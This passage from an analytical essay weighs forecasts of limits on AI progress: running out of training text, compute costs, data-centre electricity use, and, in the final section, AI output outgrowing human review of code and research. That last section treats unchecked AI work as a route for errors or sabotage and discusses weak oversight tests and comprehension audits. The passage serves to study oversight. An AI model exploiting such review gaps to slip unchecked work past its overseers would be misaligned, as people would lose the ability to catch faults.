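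The coverage was gloomier, and in December 2024 *Nature* ran a feature by Nicola Jones headlined "The AI revolution is running out of data". The article itself was more careful than the headline. In it, Villalobos doubted that anyone at the large AI companies was panicking. He estimated all the text on the internet at 3,100 trillion tokens, nearly eight times the usable stock. He thought private messages and similar text might add another 1,000 trillion, but much of it is duplicated or of poor quality, so it would delay the crossing by only a year and a half.

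The Nature feature also reports that website owners had begun to reduce the supply by blocking the programs that collect training text. In the best and most used web sources, the share of tokens behind such restrictions rose from under 3% in 2023 to between 20 and 33% in 2024. Even losing a third of the stock would bring the crossing forward by less than six months.

That same month Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a conference that the field had reached "peak data", since there is only one internet. Elon Musk went further in January 2025, saying that AI training had exhausted the sum of human knowledge. He added, "That happened basically last year" (Rogelberg 2025, *Elon Musk says AI has already gobbled up all human-produced data*).

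Taken literally, Musk's claim was wrong. The largest training sets of known size in 2024 held 15 to 18 trillion tokens, a small part of the estimated stock, and within months Meta and Alibaba had reported sets about twice as large. He may have meant that companies had used the best books and reference works, which could be true, but nobody has published a measurement. Sutskever was talking mainly about the future. His prediction that training ever larger models on ever more internet text would end is much harder to dismiss.

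### Training sets in 2025 and 2026

The table compares some published training sets with a trend that starts at Llama 3 and grows 2.4-fold a year. The figures up to 2025 come from Epoch AI's list, and the later ones come from the developers' reports: *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026).

| Model | Date | Trillions of tokens | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
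| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 15 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5 | September 2024 | 18 | 22 |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 36 | 36 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 16 | 45 |
| JoyAI-LLM Flash | April 2026 | 21 | 86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | June 2026 | 33 | 100 |
| LLM-jp-4, first phase | October 2026 | about 20 | 134 |

Alibaba's Qwen3 was exactly on the trend, and no developer in the table has used more training tokens since. Low figures from smaller developers are weak evidence against the trend, because those developers were never going to match the leaders. DeepSeek is a better test. It used about 15 trillion tokens for V3 at the end of 2024 and about 2.2 times as many for V4 a year and a half later, a growth rate of roughly 1.7 times a year.

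The largest companies may have trained on much more data without disclosing it. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) notes that OpenAI has not disclosed what it trained GPT-5 on, and *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) finds no figure for Alibaba's newer Qwen3.8 either. Epoch AI's list gives 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI released in August 2025. That figure is more than four times any other on the list, which gives no basis for it, so it is safer to leave it out.

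If the levelling off is real, a shortage of text could be the cause. The stock of text contains somewhere between 60 and 150 trillion different tokens, and the 36 trillion used to train Qwen3 equal between a quarter and 60% of that. They are only about a tenth of the effective stock of 300 trillion, a point at which a limit would have little effect, but that larger figure includes rereading. The other likely cause is that developers found better uses for their computing power than training on more web pages, and the published sizes aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

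### Reading the same text again

The best evidence on repeating training data comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, some on plenty of fresh text and others on a small amount of text repeated several times. One of the larger models was trained on the same 44 billion tokens four times. Its prediction error was only 0.5% higher than that of a model of the same size trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

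Later readings are worth less. If U is the amount of different text and R the number of repeats after the first reading, the formula that the team fitted gives an effective amount of

D' = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

where R*, which sets how fast the value fades, came out at about 15.

| Times the model reads the text | Worth, in units of fresh text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
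| 40 | 14.9 |
| No limit | 16 |

At a growth rate of 2.4 times a year, training on all the text four times therefore postpones a crossing by a year and a half, and further repetition can't postpone it by much more than three years in total. The limit could be lower in practice, because Muennighoff and colleagues also found that models got worse when trained on the same text too many times. All their models were small by present standards.

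The ceiling depends on how a model learns. Ordinary language models predict the next word. *Diffusion* models learn to fill in hidden words in any order, so each reading of the same text gives them a somewhat different exercise. According to *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), they do better than ordinary models when text is scarce. Mixing in computer code also helps. Muennighoff and colleagues found that it could double the effective amount of text, even for a model tested only on ordinary language.

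### Text written by AI models

AI models can produce text in almost any quantity. In 2024 OpenAI put its models' output at 100 billion words a day. That is over 36 trillion words a year, more than the largest published training sets contain. But producing this much text does not mean that a model will learn anything from it.

In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published an experiment in Nature that made many people think training on model-written text would ruin models. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new set of articles, trained the next model on those, and repeated the process. The text got worse with each generation, which they called model collapse. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval church towers had become a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

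Much of the damage comes from losing rare things. Suppose one page in 1,000 mentions a certain fact, and a model writes 1,000 new pages, each just as likely to mention it. There is a 37% chance that none of them does, and a model trained only on those pages can't pass the fact on. After ten generations, the chance that the fact has disappeared is about 84%. Errors also build up, because each model copies the mistakes of the one before and adds its own. Image generators have the same problem. The Nature feature mentions one that was trained partly on synthetic faces and began to draw faces with strange hash marks.

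But Shumailov's team threw away most or all of the human text at each step, which no developer has a reason to do. When they kept a tenth of the original articles in every generation, performance declined only slightly. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues centred their 2024 reply on this point. In their simple statistical model, if each generation's data replaces the old data, the error after n generations is n times the first error. If the new data is added to the old, the error is at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² times the first, which stays below 1.65. They found the same pattern when they trained small language models.

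Some researchers still think the danger is real. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues showed, also in a simplified mathematical setting, that even 1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. They too call this collapse, though a model that stops improving still works much better than one that produces nonsense. Both results assume that nobody checks the synthetic text or selects the good parts.

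Developers do choose which text to train on. DeepSeek's team filters automatically generated web pages out of its training text to avoid model collapse. For a later model, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the team also removed the output of weaker models and bad machine translations, reasoning that such text mostly repeats what the model can learn elsewhere. The team was still only exploring the large-scale use of synthetic data.

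Synthetic text made for a specific purpose can help. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the chip company Nvidia reports that adding synthetic legal material to the training of a smaller model raised its average accuracy on a set of legal tests from 64.6% to 74.7%. However, Nvidia was testing its own data, and material written to improve legal skills may resemble the test questions. *It's All Training* (2026) proposes a recipe that uses only synthetic data. Selected or purpose-made AI text can therefore partly replace human writing, but unchecked AI text is a poor substitute. As AI models produce more of the web, developers will also find it harder to tell which new pages people wrote.

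### Practice on tasks with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks that a program can score, needs less text because the model learns from its own attempts, and one problem can produce thousands of attempts. The scores add information that the model did not have, so learning from its own output in this way does not have to end in collapse.

DeepSeek trained a specialist model for each of several fields, including mathematics, coding and using software tools. It trained each specialist first on good examples and then with reinforcement learning, and a single final model learned from all of them. V4-Pro had already been trained on 33 trillion tokens before any of this began, so the reinforcement learning built on human text. The model has to be able to solve some of the problems before it can learn from its successes.

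It is unclear how far training on automatically checked problems can replace training on text. No program can reliably mark a history essay or a business plan. Good problems with reliable checkers also take work to produce, and could be the next thing to run short.

### Which premises have held

The 2022 forecast was wrong about the supply of training text. Developers could extract good text from ordinary web pages and train on it more than once, and both possibilities were partly known, or easy to test, when the forecast came out. Part of the 2024 version still holds. The amount of new human writing grows by less than 10% a year, repeated training on the same text helps only up to a point, and finding ten times as much text would delay the shortage by less than three years. The wider claim that nothing can replace human text has proved false for mathematics and programming, but nobody knows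 yet whether it holds for most other work.

Training sets kept growing, as the 2024 forecast assumed, until the spring of 2025. After that, the published sets stopped growing, and the largest companies kept theirs secret. If those companies' sets have also levelled off at around 35 trillion tokens, the crossing may never happen. That would not simply make the forecast wrong, because it was conditional on the trend continuing.

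AI progress has not stalled so far, and on several measures it has sped up since 2024. This does not prove, as some people think, that there was more text than the forecasters estimated. Even if the estimate was right, the gains could have come from reinforcement learning, better filtering or more repeated training on the same text. Internet use likewise kept growing after the central pool of IPv4 addresses ran out, although the total number of addresses was fixed at about 4.3 billion. The gains do count against the harm premise, at least for a partial shortage in subjects where a program can check the answers. A complete shortage has not happened, so its effects can still only be calculated.

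The forecasters themselves have the best record on the response premise. They expected companies to work on substitutes before the text ran out, and companies did, although reinforcement learning was attractive enough that companies might have turned to it anyway. The forecast range for when the text runs out extends to 2032. Checking that forecast will require figures on how much text the largest developers use and how often they repeat it, which most of them no longer publish.

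## Computing power against money and electricity

Even with unlimited text, a developer would have to pay for the chips and electricity to train a model. Since 2018, several researchers have calculated when the largest training runs would cost more than anyone could afford.

### The trend that would have outgrown the American economy

In 2018, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* compared the computing power used to train well-known AI systems. AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself to play Go in 2017, used 300,000 times as much as AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. OpenAI calculated that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing about 11.5-fold a year. It expected cost to limit the trend eventually, but thought the trend could last several more years. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, replied within weeks that at that rate of growth, experiments would soon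 be unaffordable.

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, put a date on it. They counted in petaFLOPS-days, where one is the work a computer does in a day at a thousand trillion calculations per second, and priced each at $450. By the end of 2021 the trend called for a model of about a million petaFLOPS-days, which would cost $450 million. American output was then about $23 trillion and they assumed it would grow 3% a year, so the crossing-date formula gives

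T = ln(23 trillion / 450 million) / (ln 11.5 − ln 1.03) = 10.8 / 2.41 = 4.5 years

This is June 2026, the date Lohn and Musser also calculated. If a dollar bought twice as much computing every two years, the date would move only to May 2027. They mistakenly put the Apollo programme at 2.2% of American GDP a year, which was its peak share of the federal budget. Using its actual share of GDP, about 0.4%, also makes little difference, bringing forward the date when a training run would cost as much as Apollo by about eight months.

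Chips would run out even sooner. Lohn and Musser estimated that data centres received 35 million AI chips a year. By December 2025, a model that kept to the trend would need every data-centre chip for three years. If they had undercounted the chips tenfold, that point would come in December 2026.

They argued that the trend had to break within two or three years, if it hadn't already, not that anyone would spend the whole of American output on one model. It had already broken. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, used about 600,000 times as much computing power as AlexNet, but only twice as much as AlphaGo Zero had used two and a half years earlier. On the trend, it would have used several hundred times as much as AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero was probably an unusually large project, which made the trend look too steep. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024), from the Washington think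 tank CNAS, gives the growth in training compute as 350 million-fold over 13 years, or about 4.5 times a year.

Epoch AI now estimates that training compute grows about fivefold a year. The old trend was 11.5-fold, so after eight years the two differ by (11.5/5)^8, a factor of about 800. The gap is similar for the largest known training run, Grok 4, which used about 5.8 million petaFLOPS-days in 2025, when Lohn and Musser's trend line had reached about 5 billion. At Lohn and Musser's price for computing, Grok 4 would have cost $2.6 billion and a model on the trend line more than $2 trillion.

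### Why capability rose anyway

Lohn and Musser expected AI to keep improving, but more slowly, with more of the progress coming from better algorithms. By 2018, better algorithms let developers match AlexNet with a twenty-fifth of the original computing power, a gain of about 1.7 times a year. By another estimate for image classification, three years of better algorithms had the same effect as ten times the computing power, or 2.2 times a year. Multiplied by fivefold annual growth in computing power, these rates give between 8 and 11 times a year, close to what the old trend would have delivered from computing power alone. However, gains on images may not carry over to other work, and developers often need large experiments to find better algorithms.

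Companies also spent far more than before. Epoch AI has estimated that the cost of the largest training runs grows by a factor of about 2.4 each year, and that Grok 4 cost roughly half a billion dollars. If that pace continued, a training run would cost as much as annual American output in about 2038. Investors would stop funding larger runs long before then, but the difference in growth rates has moved the projected date by twelve years.

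Developers also began to use more computing power after training, when a model answers a question. In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, and 88% when it used 172 times as much computing power per puzzle. That gain didn't require training a larger model, but the extra computing power adds to the cost of every question.

Extra spending on computing power brings smaller and smaller improvements. In an example from CSET, the Georgetown University centre where Lohn and Musser work, raising a computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65% to about 75%. At that rate, halving the share that fail would take about 115 times as much computing power.

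### The projected price of fewer mistakes

*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) examines how much computing power AI systems would need to make fewer mistakes. In theory, the error falls at best in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data, so halving it takes at least four times as much data. The model has to grow in proportion to the data, and the computing power needed is proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of data, so it rises at least 16-fold.

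The results in published papers were much worse. On ImageNet, a test in which a model identifies the object in a photograph, halving the error took about 512 times as much computing power. Few papers reported enough detail for that calculation, so Thompson and colleagues also used a cruder measure, the number of chips times their speed and running time. By that measure, halving the error took roughly 16,000 times as much computing power.

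The paper used the cruder measure to project the cost of future results. Some of those projections changed enormously in its 2022 revision.

| Target | Cost projected in 2020 | Cost projected in 2022 | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% error on ImageNet | $100 billion | $1 billion | 9% in 2022 |
| 30% error on COCO | $1,000 trillion | $1 million | About 34% in 2025 |

COCO tests how well a system finds objects in a picture and draws boxes around them. In 2020, the projected cost for this test was more than ten times the output of the world economy. Two years later, after a few more papers, the projected cost had fallen to about the price of a house in London.

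None of the results shown had reached either target, but the intermediate results cost far less than the 2020 curve predicted. *DINOv3* (2025), a vision model from Meta, got to about 34% error on COCO after 61,440 GPU hours of initial training, which costs less than $200,000 at $3 an hour. The 2020 curve predicted a cost of a few trillion dollars for that result. The $200,000 leaves out failed experiments and the later training for this test, but those can't account for a factor of ten million. The 2022 curve gives a reasonable estimate of a little under a million dollars.

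The 2020 curve was also wrong about ImageNet, but by less. *CoCa* (2022) reached 9% error after about five days on 2,048 of Google's chips, which would have cost about $800,000 to rent. The curve implied a cost of about $30 million.

The 5% target may be out of reach however much money is spent on computing power, because some of ImageNet's labels are wrong or ambiguous. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) reports an expert review of 676 supposed mistakes that the best models still made on ImageNet. The experts found that 298 of these were correct, ambiguous or the result of a bad label, a count that *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) also cites.

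Thompson and colleagues didn't expect anyone to pay these prices. They concluded that researchers would have to find more efficient methods, and researchers did. But the projections were a poor guide to how much more efficient the methods had to be. In 2020 a second curve, which fitted the data about equally well, put the price of 5% error on ImageNet at $10 million trillion, a hundred million times the figure in the table.

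### Half the grid for the internet

People have worried about computers' electricity use for longer. In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills published an article in *Forbes* called "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming". Mills and Lovins (1999), *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins*, contains the full text and the argument it started. Huber and Mills estimated that the internet used 8% of American electricity and all computers 13%. They thought it reasonable to project that the digital economy would use half of the country's electricity within a decade.

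They knew that chips were becoming more efficient, but argued that demand for computing was growing much faster. One of their examples suggests otherwise. They expected the best chip to go from 21 million transistors at 400 megahertz to 1,400 million at 1,800 megahertz within about ten years, while its power rose from 90 watts to 175. If we multiply transistors by speed as a crude measure of work, the later chip would do 300 times as much work for less than twice the power.

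Huber and Mills also started from figures that were too high. They assumed that a typical PC and its accessories used 1,000 watts, but scientists at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory replied that a PC and monitor used about 150. Huber and Mills also counted twice as many office computers as there were. Even if a computer used 1,000 watts and ran 12 hours a week, as they assumed, it would use 624 kilowatt-hours a year, which they rounded up to about 1,000. They believed web traffic was doubling every three months, but Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko had found in 1998 that it was doubling about once a year.

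Mills had prepared the underlying report for the Greening Earth Society, which the coal industry funded. Lovins's institute, in its introduction to Mills and Lovins, says the report's figures were too high by a factor of about eight. A scientist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory complained that the figures had become conventional wisdom despite all efforts to refute them.

Data centres used about 2% of American electricity in 2010. NASEO, the association of state energy officials, has shown that figure beside the *Forbes* forecast as a lesson in humility. The figure leaves out PCs in homes and offices, but adding them would still leave the total far below the forecast.

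### The years of flat demand

The forecast did even worse in the next period. Eric Masanet and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2020 that the world's data centres did 550% more computing work in 2018 than in 2010, yet used only about 6% more electricity. Work grew by about 26% a year, but the electricity needed for each unit of work fell by about 20% a year, which almost offset the growth.

Better chips were part of the reason. Companies also learned to run many programs on one server. A server that is busy a tenth of the time might still draw more than half its full power, so ten of them use over five times as much electricity as one fully busy server doing the same work. And companies moved their servers from back rooms into very large data centres. An old server room could use as much electricity for cooling and other overheads as for computing, while in the best large centres these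 overheads add only about 10%.

Some of these savings can happen only once. Cutting overheads from 100% to 10% reduces the total by 45%, but removing the last 10% would save only another 9%. Server utilization can't rise above 100%. Masanet and colleagues thought computing work could double once more without much extra electricity. At 26% growth a year, that doubling would take about three years.

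### Growth again

The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's total, and 485 TWh in 2025. That is a rise of 17% in one year, compared with a rise of 6% over eight years. In the United States, Berkeley Lab estimated that data centres used 4.4% of all electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028.

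Chips are still becoming more efficient, but not fast enough to offset the demand added by AI. If the electricity needed per unit of computing work still fell by 20% a year, the 17% rise in electricity use would mean that computing work grew by 46% in 2025. Sharing machines also saves less with AI servers, because their owners already keep such expensive equipment as busy as they can. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the power needed for the largest training runs was doubling every year, even after accounting for more efficient chips.

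Mills (2025), in *Testimony of Mark P. Mills*, told Congress that data centres need more power because computing has become more efficient. When computing gets cheaper, people find so many new uses for it that total electricity use rises, an effect known as the Jevons paradox. He pointed out that a smartphone with the efficiency of a 1984 computer would use more electricity than a whole building, so nobody would own one. He is right that efficiency made the industry possible. But efficiency also improved quickly between 2010 and 2018, when electricity use hardly rose, so it can't be the whole explanation. Companies now also want a new kind of computing, for which they will pay almost any electricity bill.

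Mills cited forecasts that, within about five years, new data centres would need 70 to 130 gigawatts more capacity than grid planners had expected. Running nonstop, 70 gigawatts would use 613 TWh a year. The IEA expects data centres worldwide to use about 950 TWh in 2030, 535 TWh more than in 2024. Data centres don't always run at full capacity, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the forecasts Mills cited are still at the high end. The IEA's figure implies growth of about 14% a year from 2025, slightly slower than the latest rise of 17%. If growth continued at 17%, the 2030 total would be about 1,060 TWh.

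Even 25 years later, data centres are far from using the half of American electricity that Mills forecast. On Berkeley Lab's highest estimate, they might reach an eighth by 2028. The delay matters too, because his forecast had a deadline, and anyone who built a power station in 1999 to meet the predicted demand would have waited decades for customers.

### The limits of 2026

Electricity is now delaying data centres mainly because grid connections are slow. The IEA estimates that a company can build a data centre in two or three years, while a new transmission line in a rich country takes four to eight. It warned that this could delay about a fifth of planned projects. PJM, which runs the grid for 13 eastern and midwestern states, pays power stations in advance to be available. In its December 2025 auction, the price hit the legal cap, more than eleven times the price three auctions earlier,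 and PJM still secured 6.6 gigawatts less than its target. Some developers avoid waiting for a connection by putting gas turbines next to the data centre, but turbine makers have waiting lists too.

Memory is also scarce. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory to receive data fast enough, and nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. SK Hynix and Micron had sold their 2026 output before the year began. As the makers moved production to memory for AI, ordinary memory became scarcer, and buyers of phones and laptops paid more. A new memory factory takes several years to build, so high prices can't increase supply much before the late 2020s.

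Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% in a year, according to a *Financial Times* count after first-quarter results. Two more years of growth at that rate would bring their annual spending to almost $2.3 trillion, or about 7% of American output. These companies are very profitable, but they have already started borrowing to build data centres. Their spending will surely grow more slowly soon, though it could still be enormous by then.

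In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each kind of shortage would allow in 2030. The last column shows when a developer would reach that size if its training runs grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 operations in July 2025.

| Shortage | Largest run possible in 2030, in operations | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 × 10^29 | 2029 |
| Chips | 9 × 10^29 | 2030 |
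| Time for chips to exchange results | 3 × 10^31 | 2032 |

Electricity is the first limit that growth in computing power would reach. To stay within that limit until 2030, growth would have to slow from five times a year to about 3.3 times. Epoch AI's range for the electricity limit extended about tenfold in either direction, which would shift the date when growth reaches it by 17 months either way. Training runs of this size need several gigawatts, as much as a few large nuclear reactors produce, although a developer can spread the work over several sites.

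CNAS (2024) was also optimistic, projecting that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power, could reach about a million times what OpenAI used for GPT-4, with private companies paying for all of it. The timing was less certain. Neither projection accounted for the possibility that investors would cut their funding, which is harder to estimate than chip production.

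If AI reaches one of these limits, it will improve more slowly, and people will have longer to adapt. Electricity customers may pay higher bills, and a badly managed grid could have blackouts, but a race argument whose conclusion is a slower AI industry is a weak argument for catastrophe. With one exception, the limits are also likely to arrive gradually, through longer queues and higher prices.

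Investors can stop paying within months. In the late 1990s telephone companies laid fibre-optic cable for internet traffic, which many of them, like Huber and Mills, believed was doubling every three months. When investors stopped funding them in 2001, dozens went bankrupt. Other companies bought the cables cheaply and later filled them with traffic.

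## AI output against human review

A shortage of text, money or electricity would slow AI development down. A shortage of people to check AI systems' work would not, because unchecked work can still go into use. This makes the argument about oversight the most worrying of the race arguments about AI. Its four premises are:

1. Growth: AI systems do more and more work, and the tasks get longer and harder.
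2. Supply: people's capacity to check the work can't grow as fast, and neither better tools nor AI reviewers can make up the difference.
3. Harm: some of the work that nobody checks properly contains errors or sabotage serious enough to cause a catastrophe.
4. Response: nobody slows the work or improves the checking in time.

Companies can count AI output in lines of code or finished tasks, and METR's time horizon measures the length of the tasks AI can finish. Oversight capacity is harder to measure. The usual substitutes are the number of reviewers, their hours, the share of work they look at, and how much they write about it. The difficulty of the available tests also matters, since a test that every model passes can't show which model needs watching.

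The volume of AI output and its difficulty are separate problems for reviewers. A company can hire more reviewers to handle the volume, but that doesn't help with work that no reviewer can judge. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect volume to overwhelm people long before AI systems produce anything experts can't understand. Most of the evidence so far is about volume.

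The amount of AI output people can review depends on how long checking takes compared with doing the work. If checking takes a tenth of the time a person would need to do the task, one reviewer can keep up with AI systems that do the work of ten people. If output then grows eightfold and nobody hires more reviewers, checking has to take an eightieth of the time.

### A company that doubled its output

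The most detailed study of this comes from a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their productivity within a year. He measured productivity in pull requests, which are packages of code changes that programmers submit for colleagues to check before the changes go into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

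The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this increase was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools, then subtracted the change among developers at the company whose AI use had stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46 at the level of use the company had reached by the end of the period. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools.

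Reviewers have to handle all the pull requests, whatever caused the increase. Company-wide, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The table applies the study's percentages to a company that starts with 100 pull requests.

| Pull requests | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
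| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19 | 260 |

People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, roughly in line with the growth in reviewers. The typical reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout. Reviewers mostly approved the rest without comment or left them to AI tools, and the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose ninefold. On this evidence, the supply premise holds for careful human reading, because reviewers don't seem to have got much faster at it.

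Even if reviewers had started with twice the time they needed, growth at these rates would have used up the spare half in about 13 months, by the crossing-date formula.

There is much less evidence of harm. The share of pull requests that developers merged into the product fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. Perhaps the missing reviews had never caught much, or the AI tools caught the faults instead. But these measures mostly reflect faults that somebody notices quickly, and they miss security holes or code that will be hard to change in three years. He and colleagues claim only that there was no sudden drop in quality, which seems right. Output has probably grown less at most firms, because this company was an unusually favourable case,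 with unlimited AI budgets and a lot of new code.

Public projects show a similar pattern. Bodkin and colleagues examined 2,135 collections of open-source code from AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. Between early 2024 and the spring of 2026, the typical regular contributor's code output rose 2.8-fold. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate on code with signs of AI use, and to 46% on other code. Multiplying the two changes suggests that reviewers wrote about as many comments as before, or slightly more, on nearly three times as much code. AI tools may use more lines to do the same thing, in which case reviewers' attention fell less than these figures suggest.

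Scrutiny doesn't always go where it is most needed. *On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without any explicit review. Contributors with little or no ownership of the code got these changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. When people wrote changes alone, core members got faster approval and less scrutiny.

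### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to estimate how much more research this represents. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, then under economists' simplest model of how coding and other work combine, total output grows by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. His central estimate is about 2.5. He stresses that this is his own opinion and that others at METR disagree.

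There are good reasons to discount the factor of eight. In an earlier METR experiment, developers who could use AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. People also use AI to write things they would not have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page that displays the progress of an experiment.

Low-stakes code, such as code for a throwaway chart, needs less careful review, so the work for reviewers may also have grown less than eightfold. In one version of Kwa's model, AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than high-stakes code. Over the range of cases he finds plausible, its equations imply that high-stakes code grew by a factor of 4 to 4.5, and low-stakes code by a factor of 8 to 16. These figures depend heavily on his assumption about how much AI helps with each kind, which nobody has measured. Even so, a fourfold rise in high-stakes code is a lot of extra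 work for the same reviewers, and somebody still has to decide which code is low-stakes.

### What to do with a backlog

Suppose a team can properly check 100 items a day and 209 arrive. This is close to the situation at He and colleagues' company, where the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The table assumes that 2% of items have a serious fault and that a full check catches 80% of them.

| Choice | Items released per day | Serious faults released per day |
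|---|---|---|
| Before the increase, with 100 arriving | 100 | 0.4 |
| Check 100 and let the rest wait | 100 | 0.4 |
| Fully check 100 at random (48%), release everything | 209 | 2.6 |
| Fully check the 100 riskiest, release everything | 209 | 1.5 |
| Check everything in 48% of the usual time | 209 | 1.9 |
| Fully check 100 and use an AI tool on the rest | 209 | 1.3 |

The fourth row assumes that the riskiest 100 items contain 80% of the faults. The fifth assumes that each extra minute of checking finds fewer faults than the one before, and the last assumes that the AI tool catches 60% of faults. Other assumptions would change the order. For example, if a reviewer needs an hour to understand an item, spending half an hour on each might reveal almost no faults.

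Letting the queue grow is safe but slow. After 30 days 3,270 items are waiting, which is 33 days of work, and the delay gets longer every day. Somebody will want to release the items unchecked. The danger comes from that decision, and a company can refuse to make it even when AI output far exceeds what its reviewers can check. In the other rows, releases roughly double and faults rise three- to sixfold. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a fault does, which is far less for a misplaced button on a website than for a flaw in the controls of a power station.

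Reviewers can also reduce the number of submissions they receive. The curl project, whose free program transfers data on billions of devices, used to pay people who reported security flaws. In 2025 its leader, Daniel Stenberg, complained that AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist were wearing out its small security team. The share of reports that proved to be real fell from over 15% to under 5%, and the project stopped paying for reports in January 2026. In October 2025 arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review, stopped accepting computer science surveys and opinion papers that had not already passed peer review elsewhere, because AI had made them so quick to write.

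Both decisions protected the reviewers and put no one in danger, but they also excluded some people who had something useful to say.

### Tests that are too short

People can't watch every AI system equally closely, so they use tests to decide which systems need the most attention. METR's time horizons become unreliable above about 16 hours because few of its tasks take people that long. If a model completes three out of five such tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 15% to 95%. With 20 tasks, the interval would be about half as wide.

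Longer tests are affordable but slow to make. Timing three people on each of 20 tasks that take a working month would require about 10,000 hours of work, or five years for one person. That costs little compared with training a leading model. The people can all work at once, so the timing takes a month, but someone must first write the tasks and find suitable people. For tasks that take a year, the timing would take at least a year, and if horizons double every four months, they would double three times before the first people finished. METR could estimate the times instead, but the results would be less accurate.

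When AI companies run out of useful tests, they rely on weaker evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would cause a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on a survey of its own staff. METR reviewed the argument and found the evidence inadequate. The survey was small, its answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of it. METR still agreed with the conclusion, but mainly because of evidence that came out later.

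### What people still understand

People learn what their own organisation has built partly by reading its code, and staff at the leading AI companies say they now read much less of it. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he could "barely look at raw code anymore". An Anthropic employee described days when everything broke and they realised they no longer knew what they had been doing.

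Oversight capacity may even shrink as AI use grows. In randomised experiments cited by Bodkin and colleagues, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had developers learn a new programming library with or without AI help. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. Shrinking capacity would correspond to a negative c in Joel Cohen's population equations, meaning that each increase in the faster-growing quantity lowers the ceiling. One experiment with learners is weak evidence that this would happen across a whole company, but it is plausible.

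Bodkin and colleagues want outsiders to test this understanding through "comprehension audits". An independent auditor picks a piece of research, studies it, and calls in the people responsible at short notice for an oral examination of perhaps 90 minutes. The researchers may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. At least one of them must be able to explain the design of each important part, what its code does and why they made the choices they did. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because no one in the field can.

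If they fail, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until they fix the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses its permission to release anything. The audits therefore penalize poor understanding, which Bodkin and colleagues say no published safety regime for leading AI companies now does.

Audits have an advantage over ordinary review because the number needed doesn't grow with the amount of work. If a share f of all projects would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)^n.

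| Share of projects that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 17 |

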